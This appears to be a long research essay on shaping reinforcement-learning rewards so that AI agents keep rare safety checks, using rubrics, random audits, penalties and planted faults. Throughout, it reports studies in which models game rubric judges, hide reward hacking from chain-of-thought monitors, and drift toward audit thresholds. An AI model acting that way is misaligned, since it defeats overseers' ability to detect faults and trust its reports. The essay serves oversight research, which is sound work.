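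The fall in hacking-related words greatly overstates the fall in openly discussed hacks. If hacks became 26 percent more common, as the features of the solutions suggest, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Anyone counting suspicious words would have thought that hacking had become much rarer, even though most hacks were still visible in the reasoning.

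OpenAI had found the same danger earlier. In *CoT Monitoring*, Baker and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to watch a more advanced reasoning model for reward hacking as it trained on coding tasks. The monitor worked much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. But *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by thezvi, reports that under enough training pressure, models learn to write reasoning that hides their intentions. It argues that developers should never train on the signal they rely on to detect misbehaviour.

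Some rewards for reasoning may be safer because they do not penalize a model for what it discloses. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* measured how much a model's reasoning affected its answer, and whether a reader could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Outcome-graded training improved accuracy but did not reliably improve either measure. Adding rewards for both improved them without reducing accuracy. Such rewards would still do little to preserve a confirmatory check, because it doesn't change the answer.

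To protect a rare check, a developer should score the command and its result. Rewarding the sentence "I confirmed that the backup exists" would encourage the agent to write it whether or not it had looked. Penalizing "I will skip the backup check" could teach the agent to skip the check without saying so. Yuan and colleagues avoid both problems by scoring only the action that the model chooses. People can then still read the reasoning to learn why the agent skipped a check.

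## Checklist and rubric rewards

A rule engine can score only what a programmer has turned into code. A checklist reward, or rubric reward, can also cover requirements in ordinary language, because a language model usually does the judging. Training on one takes four steps:

1. A person or a language model writes yes-or-no items for the task and gives each a weight.
2. A judge reads each attempt and decides which items it meets.
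3. A program adds up the weights of those items and divides by the total weight.
4. GRPO or a similar algorithm trains the agent on the result.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write the reward as

(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each w is the weight of an item, and each c is 1 if the attempt meets that item and 0 otherwise. RLVR is the special case in which the only item is a correct result.

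A checklist can greatly increase an agent's reward for a check that is rarely useful. If the backup is missing in one task out of 100, confirming that it exists adds at most 0.01 to the average reward under outcome grading. A checklist item that requires the check rewards it in every task, so if that item is one of ten with equal weight, the check adds 0.1.

### One safety item among ten

Suppose one of the ten items requires the agent to confirm that a backup exists before deleting anything. Of the other nine, six describe the finished cleanup and three cover matters such as a clear final message. An agent that deletes without checking for a backup can still meet those nine items and earn 90 percent of the reward.

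If half the rollouts in a group perform the check and the rollouts differ in nothing else, GRPO still strongly favours the check, giving a normalized advantage of +1 to rollouts that include it and −1 to those that don't. The effect weakens when other rubric items vary too. If half the rollouts with the check and half of those without it also miss five other items, the average difference in advantage between the two groups falls from 2 to 0.39.

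The problem is worse when the backup is missing and the agent cannot make one, because an agent that stops then earns no credit for the six cleanup items. The next table compares the weighted sum with a reward that is zero if the attempt fails the safety item.

| What the agent does | Weighted sum | Safety item as a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the backup and finishes the cleanup | 1.0 | 1.0 |
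| Deletes without looking | 0.9 | 0 |
| Finds no backup and stops | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Finds no backup and deletes anyway | 0.9 | 0 |

If the backup is missing in 1 percent of tasks, an agent that always looks for it and stops when it is missing averages 0.994 under the weighted sum. An agent that always looks but deletes regardless averages 0.999. An agent trained on the weighted sum therefore learns to look, but gets a slightly higher reward for ignoring what it finds. With the condition, the careful agent still averages 0.994, while the other drops to 0.99.

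A larger weight could also solve the problem, but the safety item would need more than 40 percent of the total. Ordinary importance labels give it much less. Gunjal and colleagues weight "essential" items at 1.0 and "important" ones at 0.7, so one essential item alongside nine important ones carries 14 percent.

Making the reward conditional on a safety item also has drawbacks. If the judge wrongly marks the item as failed, the attempt loses all its reward. If no rollout in a group meets the condition, they all get zero reward and the model learns nothing from that group.

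Published rewards already use conditions, though mostly to protect function or format:

- *PrismaCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code that produces images, gives zero to programs that fail to run and scores the rest on a rubric.
- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) handles critical violations, such as endlessly repeated text, separately from the other items.
- Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CM2*, let one item be a prerequisite for another. If confirming the backup were a prerequisite for the cleanup items, an agent that deleted first and looked afterwards would earn nothing for the cleanup.

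Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, make passing the tests the priority. Their reward for a coding agent is

- γ + (1 − γ)s if the work passes the tests
- (1 − γ)s if it fails

Here s is the rubric score, between 0 and 1, and γ is a number between 0.5 and 1. With γ at 0.7, passing attempts earn at least 0.7 and failing ones at most 0.3. An agent that stops because there is no backup, and so fails the tests, would earn less than any agent that deleted recklessly and passed. If the safety item replaced the tests in the formula, that order would reverse.

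Han and colleagues' rubrics can also discourage checking, since they may include an item against repeated, ineffective validation. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers shorten the example attempts by removing low-value actions when doing so does not change whether the final program works. Checking for a backup that turns out to exist fits that description.

### Results with checklists

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tested checklists on ordinary instructions to a chatbot. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read answers of varying quality to each of 130,000 instructions and listed the ways an answer could fail. It then scored pairs of answers on each item, and small programs helped score the items that code can verify. The researchers used the weighted scores to pick the better answer in each pair and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer it.

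The trained model's score on InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, rose from 78.1 to 84.1. Training with the same judge but no checklist lowered the score from 78.1 to 76.1, so the checklist seems to have helped. Of the methods compared, only checklist training improved results on all five benchmarks, although its average on IFEval rose only from 77.3 to 78.6. All the answers used in training were generated before it began, so the model had little chance to find and refine ways of fooling the judge. Even so, in early experiments the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added an item against this to every checklist.

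Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO, so their model learned from its own new attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, each with a checklist of 7 to 20 items. In their best method, the judge read the whole checklist and gave one overall score. Training with this method raised the score on the medical benchmark HealthBench by up to 31 percent, in relative terms, compared with training on a plain rating from 1 to 10. A weighted sum of the item scores did less well, but it has an advantage for safety because, unlike an overall score, it lets the developer control how much the safety item counts.

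How well the lists worked depended on what they were written from. In another HealthBench experiment, models trained with lists based on reference answers scored 35.9 percent, compared with 32.0 percent for lists written without them. A generic list for all questions also did worse than lists written for each question. But a list based on examples could easily leave out a rare check. Zhang and colleagues' annotating model writes each list from a recorded attempt, so if the recorded agent never looked for a backup, the list may not mention that step.

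In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured coding agents' checking before and after training. As an agent worked on a training task, a judge used a rubric to choose among several possible next actions or short sequences of actions. The rubric had four equally weighted criteria, one of which covered following a workflow that includes running tests. The researchers fine-tuned the agent only on attempts that passed the hidden tests, and compared this with fine-tuning on passing attempts made without the rubric.

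| | Before training | Passing attempts | Passing attempts guided by rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model: issues solved | 28.0% | 36.6% | 39.3–42.6% |
| Weaker model: attempts that ran tests | 76.6% | 81.7% | 86.9–89.6% |
| Stronger model: issues solved | 48.0% | 46.8% | 50.6% |
| Stronger model: attempts that ran tests | 96.0% | 97.0% | 95.8% |

Selecting on results alone made the weaker model run tests more often, and the rubric increased this further. The stronger model already ran tests in nearly every attempt, which left little room for improvement. The study did not use reinforcement learning, and running tests helps an agent pass, so its results are weaker evidence about checks that don't affect the grade.

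Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents that hold conversations and call tools. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 8 to 12 points higher on three benchmarks than the same model fine-tuned only on examples. They report overall scores but not how often the agent made any particular check.

### How models exploit the judge and the list

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and had three stronger models review the rubric items the judge credited. All three rejected 39 percent of newly credited medical items early in training and 65 percent by the end. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

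About a third of the wrong credits went to answers that met only one part of a multi-part item. A judge could make this mistake with an item requiring a backup that "exists and is less than a day old", and splitting the item in two would help. In roughly another third, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't state. For example, a judge could infer from a successful deletion that the agent must have looked for a backup.

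Using a stronger judge did not fix gaps in the rubrics. After a model was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge, the three reviewers preferred it to the original on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much wordier. Items that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight. Mahmoud and colleagues note that a model can satisfy many safety items by adding a stock disclaimer.

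In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known weaknesses in the reward to see when a model would find them. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 for one of four irrelevant features: certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of its own answer, or a set format. They tested each feature on two sets of tasks.

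In six of the eight settings, the model learned the shortcut, and its total reward rose while the ordinary score stalled or fell. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, depending on the setting. Training with the self-praise bonus on medical questions lowered the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

Wang and colleagues found that models learned a shortcut sooner when it already tended to accompany good answers. This could be a problem for rubric items about checking. If careful agents also tend to say "I verified this", and the judge gives credit for the sentence, training may quickly reinforce the sentence. Wang and colleagues did not test that phrase, and their bonus for using a shortcut was much larger than the credit for one item in a ten-item rubric.

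*Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores each group on a random subset of the checklist to make such templates less rewarding. If each subset contains five of ten equally weighted items, the safety item has a weight of 0.2 in half the groups, on average, and zero in the rest. Its average weight is unchanged, but half the groups give no signal about it. A developer could avoid this by always including the safety item.

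### When a model judges itself

A model that grades its own answers against a checklist can raise its reward by becoming more lenient. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Soft-SVeRL* by training a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions while the same parameters judged its answers. The model's score on IFEval, which checks answers with exact rules, fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent in 400 steps. The researchers call this "always-yes collapse" because the judge drifts towards approving everything.

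A weak judge alone doesn't explain the fall. With the initial model as judge, the score was 73.8 percent after 200 steps, almost exactly where it started. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, it reached 85.0 percent after 500 steps. Dash and colleagues partly stabilised self-judging with labelled examples, repeated votes and a penalty for approving items in failed answers, and this version scored 77.0 percent after 100 steps.

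Outside judges also approve too often. GPT-OSS-20B accepted 87.3 percent of the items that answers met but rejected only 71.7 percent of unmet items. At those rates, an agent that skips the backup check would still get credit for it 28 percent of the time. The average reward gained by doing the check instead of skipping it would fall from 0.1 to 0.059.

Judging items separately can still be better than asking for a single verdict, because independent errors partly average out. Dash and colleagues prove that, for an attempt that fails at least one item, a checklist gives a more accurate training update if

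(expected checklist score)² + 1/(4K) ≤ chance that a single verdict wrongly passes the attempt

K is the number of items, and the proof assumes independent errors. An attempt that misses only the safety item among ten has an expected score of 0.81 at GPT-OSS-20B's measured rates. The left side is then 0.69 and the right side 0.34, so the proof's guarantee does not cover this case. The problem is partial credit, which gives a high score to an attempt that fails the most important item.

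### Trading one item against another

In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) looked for such trades before training. They studied search agents, which retrieve passages and cite them in their answers. In saved attempts, they replaced a citation with one to a real passage that the agent had never retrieved, then recomputed the reward. With the most favourable replacement, the altered attempt scored at least as well as the original in 6.66 percent of cases.

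In the test, adding a penalty of 1.2 for citing an unretrieved passage stopped every replacement of an original citation with one to such a passage. A stricter reward with several more penalties let 3.37 percent of these replacements through. In one case, the replacement raised the original reward by 0.81, and the new penalty turned this gain into a loss of 0.39. But the stricter reward also deducted 0.8 for the original citation, because annotators had not listed that passage as support. The replacement avoided this deduction, so it produced a net gain of 0.41. Adding safety items can therefore weaken a reward if breaking one makes it easier to satisfy another.

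Liu and colleagues then trained two agents the same way, except that only one was subject to the 1.2 penalty. Of that agent's 58,368 training attempts, 18 triggered the penalty. Those 18 attempts fell in seven groups, and in two of those groups the penalty did not change the advantages.

According to the paper, a penalty cancels if every rollout in a group receives it. Cancellation cannot explain both cases, because two full groups of eight would take 16 of the 18 attempts and leave only two for the other five groups. Another possible cause is division by the standard deviation, which can hide the size of a difference in reward.

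The agent trained with the penalty was 2.0 percentage points more precise in citing relevant passages, but it broke the rule seven times in 3,840 test attempts, while the other agent never did. With one training run for each agent and so few penalties, chance may explain both differences. Rare violations provide little training signal, even when the detector is exact. A checklist item for a check that agents often skip would produce many more useful comparisons.

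### Evidence that the agent did the check

A checklist can protect a check only if the judge can tell whether the agent made it, which depends on what the judge reads.

| What the grader reads | Example | What it can establish about a backup check |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer | Gunjal and colleagues; Mahmoud and colleagues | Whether the agent says it checked |
| The final code changes | Raghavendra and colleagues | Almost nothing, unless the check left a trace in the code |
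| The tool calls and their outputs | Zhang and colleagues | Whether the agent ran the check, and what came back |
| The answer compared with the log by a program | Liu and colleagues | Whether a claim matches a recorded result |

In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) hid the agent's log from the judge because an agent's reasoning can sway the judge. They used rubrics to choose the best of 16 proposed fixes, which raised the share of issues solved by Qwen3-Coder to 54.2 percent, compared with 50.2 percent for the best rival method. Their rubrics include items against weakening tests, which a judge can check from the code changes, but a deletion command leaves no such evidence of whether the agent looked first.

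The wording of the checklist item also matters. It can require that, before the first deletion, the log contain a command that lists the storage volume's backups and system output showing at least one backup.

A log has limits too. Zhang and colleagues partly simulate their tools with a language model, so a tool's output can be invented even when the agent really made the call. Liu and colleagues point out that retrieving a passage does not prove that it supports the answer. Similarly, a backup that appears in a listing may be damaged, and only a trial restoration would show that it works.

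### Surgical checklists

In surgery, too, recording a step is different from doing it. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals around the world and compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the complication rate from 11.0 to 7.0 percent. Teams also completed all six of the safety steps that the study measured for 56.7 percent of patients, up from 34.2 percent. But the study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed to these improvements.

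Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no such benefit in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. They compared outcomes at 101 hospitals for more than 100,000 operations in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist and a similar number in the three months after. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. The results are consistent with a modest reduction in deaths, but not with the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues saw.

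Ontario's hospitals reported very high compliance with the checklist. In an accompanying editorial, *The Checklist Conundrum*, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that many teams had probably not used it properly, and that performing the listed actions, rather than ticking the boxes, prevents complications. Urbach and colleagues did not observe operations, so we cannot tell from their data whether he was right.

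For *Implementing a Surgical Checklist: More Than Checking a Box* (2012), Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations on children at a hospital whose records showed full compliance with the part of the checklist that comes before the first incision. In all 142, the team left out at least one item. A reward based on those records would have given every team full marks.

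## Random audits: how often and how severe

Researchers discovered the omissions in surgery only because they watched the operations, and a developer can do something similar in training. A fast check, the weak verifier, still grades every attempt. In an audit, a slower and more reliable check, the strong verifier, examines an attempt chosen at random, and the developer changes the reward if the audit finds a fault. The developer has to decide how often to audit and how much reward to deduct for a fault.

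### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer cannot, in general, find the wrong answers by analysing data that training already produces. If a developer could, audits would be unnecessary. The proof covers a verifier that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. The training record contains the tasks, the model's answers and their grades, and the model's parameters and gradients at each step.

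The proof compares two possible worlds, one in which every accepted answer is right and one in which some are wrong. The verifier gives the same grades in both. If training starts from the same model and makes the same random choices, the first task, answer, grade and update are identical in both worlds, and so is every later step. Any monitor that reads only the record must reach the same verdict in both, so it either raises a false alarm in the first world or misses the errors in the second.

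A monitor can know that some answers are wrong without knowing which ones. For any accepted answer, the records would be the same whether it was right or wrong. A monitor that relies on those records will therefore misjudge the answer with probability at least one half in at least one of those two cases.

By the same reasoning, no method that uses only the record can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers. Two worlds can have the same record even though the accepted answers that are right in one are wrong in the other. An update that makes errors rarer in one world then makes correct answers rarer in the other. Neither more grades from the same verifier nor a penalty for drifting from the starting model can provide the guarantee.

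These are limits on guarantees, and Moya and colleagues note that knowledge of what a task requires can rule out some of the possible worlds. An agent's commands are part of the record, so anyone who knows that the task required a backup check can see from the log whether the agent made it. But the record doesn't include the requirement itself. If an attempt counts as correct only when the agent also made the check, an attempt that leaves a clean database but skips the check is an accepted error, and the theorem applies.

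Accepted errors can also become more common during training, since they earn the same reward as correct answers. In simple simulated problems, the result depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. When that share was 10 percent, training raised both reward and correctness. At 30 percent, correctness rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. At 50 percent, correctness fell throughout.

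### A correction built on audits

An audit supplies the missing information by establishing whether an accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues use it in a method called projected audit correction, which adds three steps to each update:

1. It uses the errors found in audits to estimate which change in the model's parameters would make accepted errors more likely.
2. It removes any part of that change that would alter how often the verifier accepts answers.
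3. It moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

Every accepted answer is either right or wrong, so if errors become rarer while the acceptance rate stays the same, correct answers must become more common by the same amount. This holds exactly only for very small steps. The guarantee also requires that the correction be stronger than the ordinary reward's push towards errors and that the audits cover all the errors.

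The researchers tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. Each prompt gave a table of rules and six digits, and the model had to replace each digit with two others. The verifier checked only the last two of the resulting twelve digits. Every prompt also contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on examples of correct solutions, copied hints and answers with a wrong ending. The researchers then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 answers in each, using five random seeds.

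| Training | Accepted by the verifier | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO without audits | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With audits of all accepted answers | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With audits of half of them | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| With audits of a quarter of them | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Auditing a quarter of accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing them all. The lower figure for auditing half is within the variation between runs. The second step of the method made learning faster but did not improve the final result. When all accepted answers were audited, correctness after five rounds was 85.0 percent with that step and 65.6 percent without it, but the version without it finished at 98.4 percent.

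When the method audits one answer in four, it gives each error it finds four times the weight, so the estimate is right on average. But it then rescales the whole correction to a size that does not depend on the audits, which cancels the extra weight. The experiment therefore made audits rarer without making them more severe, and lost very little.

Audits were productive here because errors were common, with 56 percent of accepted answers wrong at the start. If only 1 percent of accepted attempts contained a fault, 72 audits would find none about half the time, leaving no basis for a correction.

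### How large a penalty has to be

The simplest use of an audit is to subtract reward when it finds a fault. In the earlier notation, a check costs c in every task, and it saves a reward of Δ in a share q of tasks. Skipping the check therefore gains c − qΔ on average. Let a be the probability of an audit and F the penalty, and suppose that an audit always detects a skipped check. An agent then does better to check if

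a × F > c − qΔ

If a check lowers the reward by 0.005 and never affects the grade, auditing one attempt in 100 with a penalty of 1 for skipping the check is enough, because the average penalty for skipping it is 0.01, which is greater than 0.005.

The penalty must be much larger when the check should stop the agent. An agent that finds no backup earns 0 if it stops and 1 if it deletes the data anyway, so the audit rate times the penalty (a × F) must exceed 1. Cancelling the reward for an attempt that fails an audit is a penalty of 1, which can at most make the agent indifferent, and only if the developer audits every attempt. At an audit rate of 5 percent, the penalty must exceed the reward for 20 successful tasks.

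The product a × F is the expected fine. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) used the same idea to analyse law enforcement. In Becker's model, people commit an offence if they expect it to serve them better than their other options. For someone who cares only about the average result, a 1 percent chance of a $1,000 fine deters as much as a 10 percent chance of a $100 fine. Catching offenders uses police and court time, whereas a fine only transfers money. The cheapest way to deter such people is therefore to catch very few offenders and fine them very heavily.

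This conclusion depends on people's attitudes to risk. Rare heavy fines deter more if people dislike risk, and frequent light ones deter more if they like it. Becker cites a common view among people with judicial experience that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. He also cites studies of seven felonies that usually found the same. Within the model, this means that offenders like risk. Another explanation, suggested by the experiments on rare events, is that people give too little weight to a fine they seldom see.

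An algorithm that maximizes average reward is risk-neutral, so frequent light fines and rare heavy ones should work equally well on it, apart from noise. But standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the earlier group of eight successful rollouts, four check for a backup, which lowers their reward by 0.005 each. Without an audit, the advantages are −1 for checking and +1 for skipping. If an audit fines one of the four that skipped the check, that rollout gets an advantage of about −2.65 and the other seven get about +0.38, whether the fine is 1 or 1,000.

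On average across many such groups, training favours the check only if the developer audits more than about a quarter of the rollouts. A larger penalty does not lower that threshold. If checking does not reduce reward, however, groups without a penalty have no effect, and any nonzero audit rate favours the check.

### Inspections of people

In experiments on people, Becker's two policies had different effects when inspections were rare. *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment* (Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues, 2021) reports four studies in which 816 students and online participants were repeatedly tempted to break a rule. Frequent inspections with small fines reduced violations more than rare inspections with large fines, although the expected fine was the same. This held even when the researchers announced the size of the fine in advance. The difference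 was greatest when inspections were rarest and disappeared at moderate inspection rates.

Traffic records also suggest that the size of a fine matters less than receiving one. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (2020) used speed-camera data on more than a million cars. After drivers received a ticket, they sped a third less often and their rate of reoffending fell by 70 percent. Higher fines had only a limited additional effect. However, the study does not measure how drivers respond to more frequent enforcement.

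A heavier penalty can make people less safe if it pushes them towards a worse option. Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, had 85 online participants choose repeatedly among three buttons. After each choice, the screen showed what all three would have paid.

| Button | Usual result | Chance of losing 20 points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
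| Safe | 3 points in 45% of rounds, otherwise 0 | 0% | 1.35 |
| Moderately risky | 2 points, minus any penalty | 3% | 1.34 before the penalty |
| Very risky | 1.5 points | 6% | 0.21 |

With no penalty, people's choices led to an accident rate of 1.9 percent. A penalty of 0.4 on the moderately risky button lowered the rate to 1.4 percent, but a penalty of 0.8 lowered it only to 1.8 percent. The larger penalty cut that button's usual result to 1.2 points, less than the 1.5 points from the very risky button, which carried no penalty. People chose the very risky button 23 percent of the time, up from 6 percent under the smaller penalty.

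In a second experiment, with 161 participants, the safe button gave a fixed number of points. When it gave 0.6 points, raising the penalty from 0.4 to 0.8 increased the accident rate from 2.5 to 3.6 percent, even after 25 rounds of practice. When it gave 1.35 points, the rate rose from 1.9 to 2.3 percent.

A developer could make the same mistake by penalizing an agent for deleting a storage volume without a check, but not for overwriting it. An algorithm that learns from average rewards would avoid overwriting the volume if the resulting damage lowered the grade enough. If the grader missed the damage, the agent would learn from the penalty to overwrite the volume instead of deleting it.

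Random inspections can improve workplace safety. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that had received a random inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to the US Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The comparison measures the effect of an inspection, so it cannot show how firms respond to a higher chance of being inspected.

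Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, varied the chance of an audit in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road with public money. In randomly chosen areas, officials learned before construction began that government auditors were certain to come. Elsewhere, the chance stayed at its usual level of about 4 percent. Engineers later took samples from the roads and estimated what each had really cost. They could not account for 27.7 percent of spending on the main road items in villages without the extra audits, and 19.2 percent in villages with them. The unexplained share was no lower where auditors also came during construction, so the threat of an audit probably caused the reduction.

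About a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. Auditors found problems in 90 percent of the villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as incomplete receipts, and did not prove theft. Olken had raised the audit rate about 25-fold, but prosecutions were rare, and the main penalty was having the findings read out at a village meeting. Village heads who faced re-election within two years had more to lose, and in their villages the estimated share of money missing fell to about 6 percent.

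Officials under audit also gave more of the project's jobs to relatives, and the auditors did not examine hiring. This resembles the switch to the unpenalized button, although officials may have had other reasons to hire people they knew. An audit of an AI agent likewise deters only the faults the auditor can prove, so the auditor should read the command log as well as the closing message. The agent's faults may also shift to something the auditor doesn't examine.

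### Frequent and rare fines in model training

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested Becker's prediction by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen language model to answer chat prompts. The weak verifier was a small reward model, which is trained to score answers as people or other models would. The strong verifier was the average score from two larger reward models, which stood in for true quality.

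An answer that escaped an audit earned its weak score. An audited answer earned

strong score − F × max(0, excess − tolerance)

The excess is the weak score minus the strong score, which is how much the weak verifier overrated the answer. The researchers set the tolerance so that one in ten of the original model's answers exceeded it.

Without audits, 41 percent of the model's gain in the weak score was not matched by a gain in the strong score. What a model learned depended on the faults of its grader. Another reward model in the study rewarded displays of diligence, and the Qwen models trained on it left 67 percent of simple factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. A grader that rewards signs of checking could plausibly have a similar effect on an agent.

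Wang and colleagues then varied the audit rate and the fine while keeping their product at 1, with three training runs per setting. Because the audits made the strong score part of training, the researchers did not use it as their main measure of success. Instead, two other language models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 300 prompts.

| Audit rate | F | Win rate against the original model | Gain per 1,000 audits |
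|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.666 | – |
| 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 0.0010 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 0.0028 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 0.0008 |

Each tenfold rise in the audit rate increased the win rate by 0.039 (95 percent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.065). But nearly all of the improvement came between audit rates of 2 and 5 percent. Raising the rate from 5 to 20 percent quadrupled the number of audits and added 0.005 to the win rate. The experiment is therefore better evidence against very rare audits than for auditing as often as possible.

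The rare heavy fines did suppress the behaviour they targeted, cutting the unsupported share of the gain from 41 to 20 percent, but the answers hardly improved. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to noise in the updates. Their algorithm compares answers to the same prompt, as GRPO does, but does not divide by the standard deviation, so a large fine has its full effect. Each update used 512 answers. At an audit rate of 2 percent, about ten of them would be audited, and at the start of training only about one of those ten would exceed the tolerance. At 20 percent, the same total penalty would be spread over about ten answers.

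A single heavily fined answer can therefore dominate an update, which discourages everything in that answer, including its good parts. The lowest advantage in training was −28.7 with audits at 2 percent, −7.5 at 20 percent, and −1.3 without audits. Dividing by the standard deviation would prevent such extreme values but also discard the size of the fine. A developer who wants to keep that information and avoid the noise has to audit more often.

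Frequent audits also bring more of the strong verifier's scores into training, which could improve answers without any deterrence. To test this, the researchers ran audits at a 5 percent rate that replaced the weak score with the strong one but imposed no fine. The win rate was 0.680, compared with 0.709 with a fine. This suggests that, at that rate, the fine mattered more than the extra scores. They did not run the same test at 20 percent, where audits would have added more of the strong verifier's scores.

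The study also compared random audits with targeted ones, which examined an answer whenever the weak verifier scored it much higher than a second small reward model did. Targeted audits had a win rate of 0.731, the highest of any partial auditing scheme. But the two reward models disagreed more as training went on, so the rule audited 8.2 percent of answers instead of the intended 5 percent. The gain per 1,000 audits was 0.0026, about the same as for random audits at 5 percent.

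Targeted audits also give the model a threshold to stay under. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below it, an excess of 3.7 percent compared with 0.1 percent under random audits. This is only a hint of evasion, because the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Random audits have no such threshold, and their cost stays fixed.

These results come from one model trained under one reward model, and every model trained in the study had only 1 to 2 billion parameters. The tasks were chat prompts, and the weak verifier was a learned judge, which a model can exploit in different ways than it can a test suite. Larger agents that run commands may respond differently to the same penalties.

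Wang and colleagues and Moya and colleagues audited models' answers, but neither team audited whether a model had performed a safety step. An audit of answers can find a poor reply or a wrong digit, but an agent that deleted a database without looking for a backup would pass as long as the result was clean. Nobody appears to have trained agents with random audits of their safety checks while varying the audit rate and the penalty.

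If the auditor is also a model in training, the developer has to reward it too. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) bases both models' rewards on the combination of what the working model did, whether the auditor inspected it, and whether the auditor caught the error, and warns that the two models may otherwise collude. Even without collusion, an auditor rewarded only for the faults it finds will earn less as agents become more careful, and may stop looking.

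### Planted faults

A developer can also make a rare check matter more often by planting the fault it guards against. For example, the developer could remove the backup in 10 percent of training tasks, instead of relying on the 1 percent where it is missing anyway. If the grader detects lost data, the check then saves ten times as many results. This raises the average value of checking as much as auditing another 9 percent of attempts with a penalty of 1, but it uses the ordinary grader instead of extra audits. An auditor would also have more faults to find.

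Making a hazard more common also gives the learning algorithm more examples to learn from. If a hazard normally appears in one in 1,000 tasks and the developer plants it in 5 percent of them, the chance that a batch of 64 tasks contains it rises from about 6 percent to 96 percent. The best evidence that this can work is still the experiment in which making 10 percent of mathematics problems unanswerable restored "I don't know" answers in three of four models.

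Planting faults can backfire if the grader rewards the wrong response to them. Suppose the agent has no permission to make a new backup, and stopping earns 0. If planted faults raise the share of tasks with a fault from 1 percent to 10 percent, an agent that checks and stops loses the reward ten times as often, so training discourages the check more strongly. To prevent this, the developer has to give full marks for stopping in those tasks.

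Under standard GRPO, planting the fault in 10 percent of tasks is not enough to preserve the check if each check slightly reduces the reward, because the check then has to save the result in more than half of all tasks. Removing the penalty for checking, or the division by the standard deviation, would be more practical than planting the fault in most of the training set.

Airports use planted faults to keep security screeners alert. Software inserts false images of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, a practice called threat image projection, and tells the screener afterwards that the image was false. This gives screeners regular practice at finding something they might otherwise never see, and lets the airport measure how often they miss it. The laboratory studies of rare targets support the idea, but they suggest that occasional false images may not be enough, since bursts in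 which targets were common are what helped in those studies.

Screeners see the false images during their ordinary work, but an agent's parameters are fixed by the time it is working, so its planted faults have to be included in training. They also have to look like real faults. If every volume with a planted fault has an unusual name, the agent can learn to check only the volumes with unusual names. Similarly, coding agents trained on planted faults learned to write tests that were better at catching familiar kinds of fault than the natural mistakes of other models.

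Planted faults are useful in evaluation even if developers never train on them, because they know where each fault is. In the earlier 500-task example, training raised the expected number of data losses only from 0.5 to 3, an increase that is easy to miss. With backups missing in 10 percent of the tasks, the number would rise from 5 to 30.

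## Choosing which attempts to audit and how to correct them

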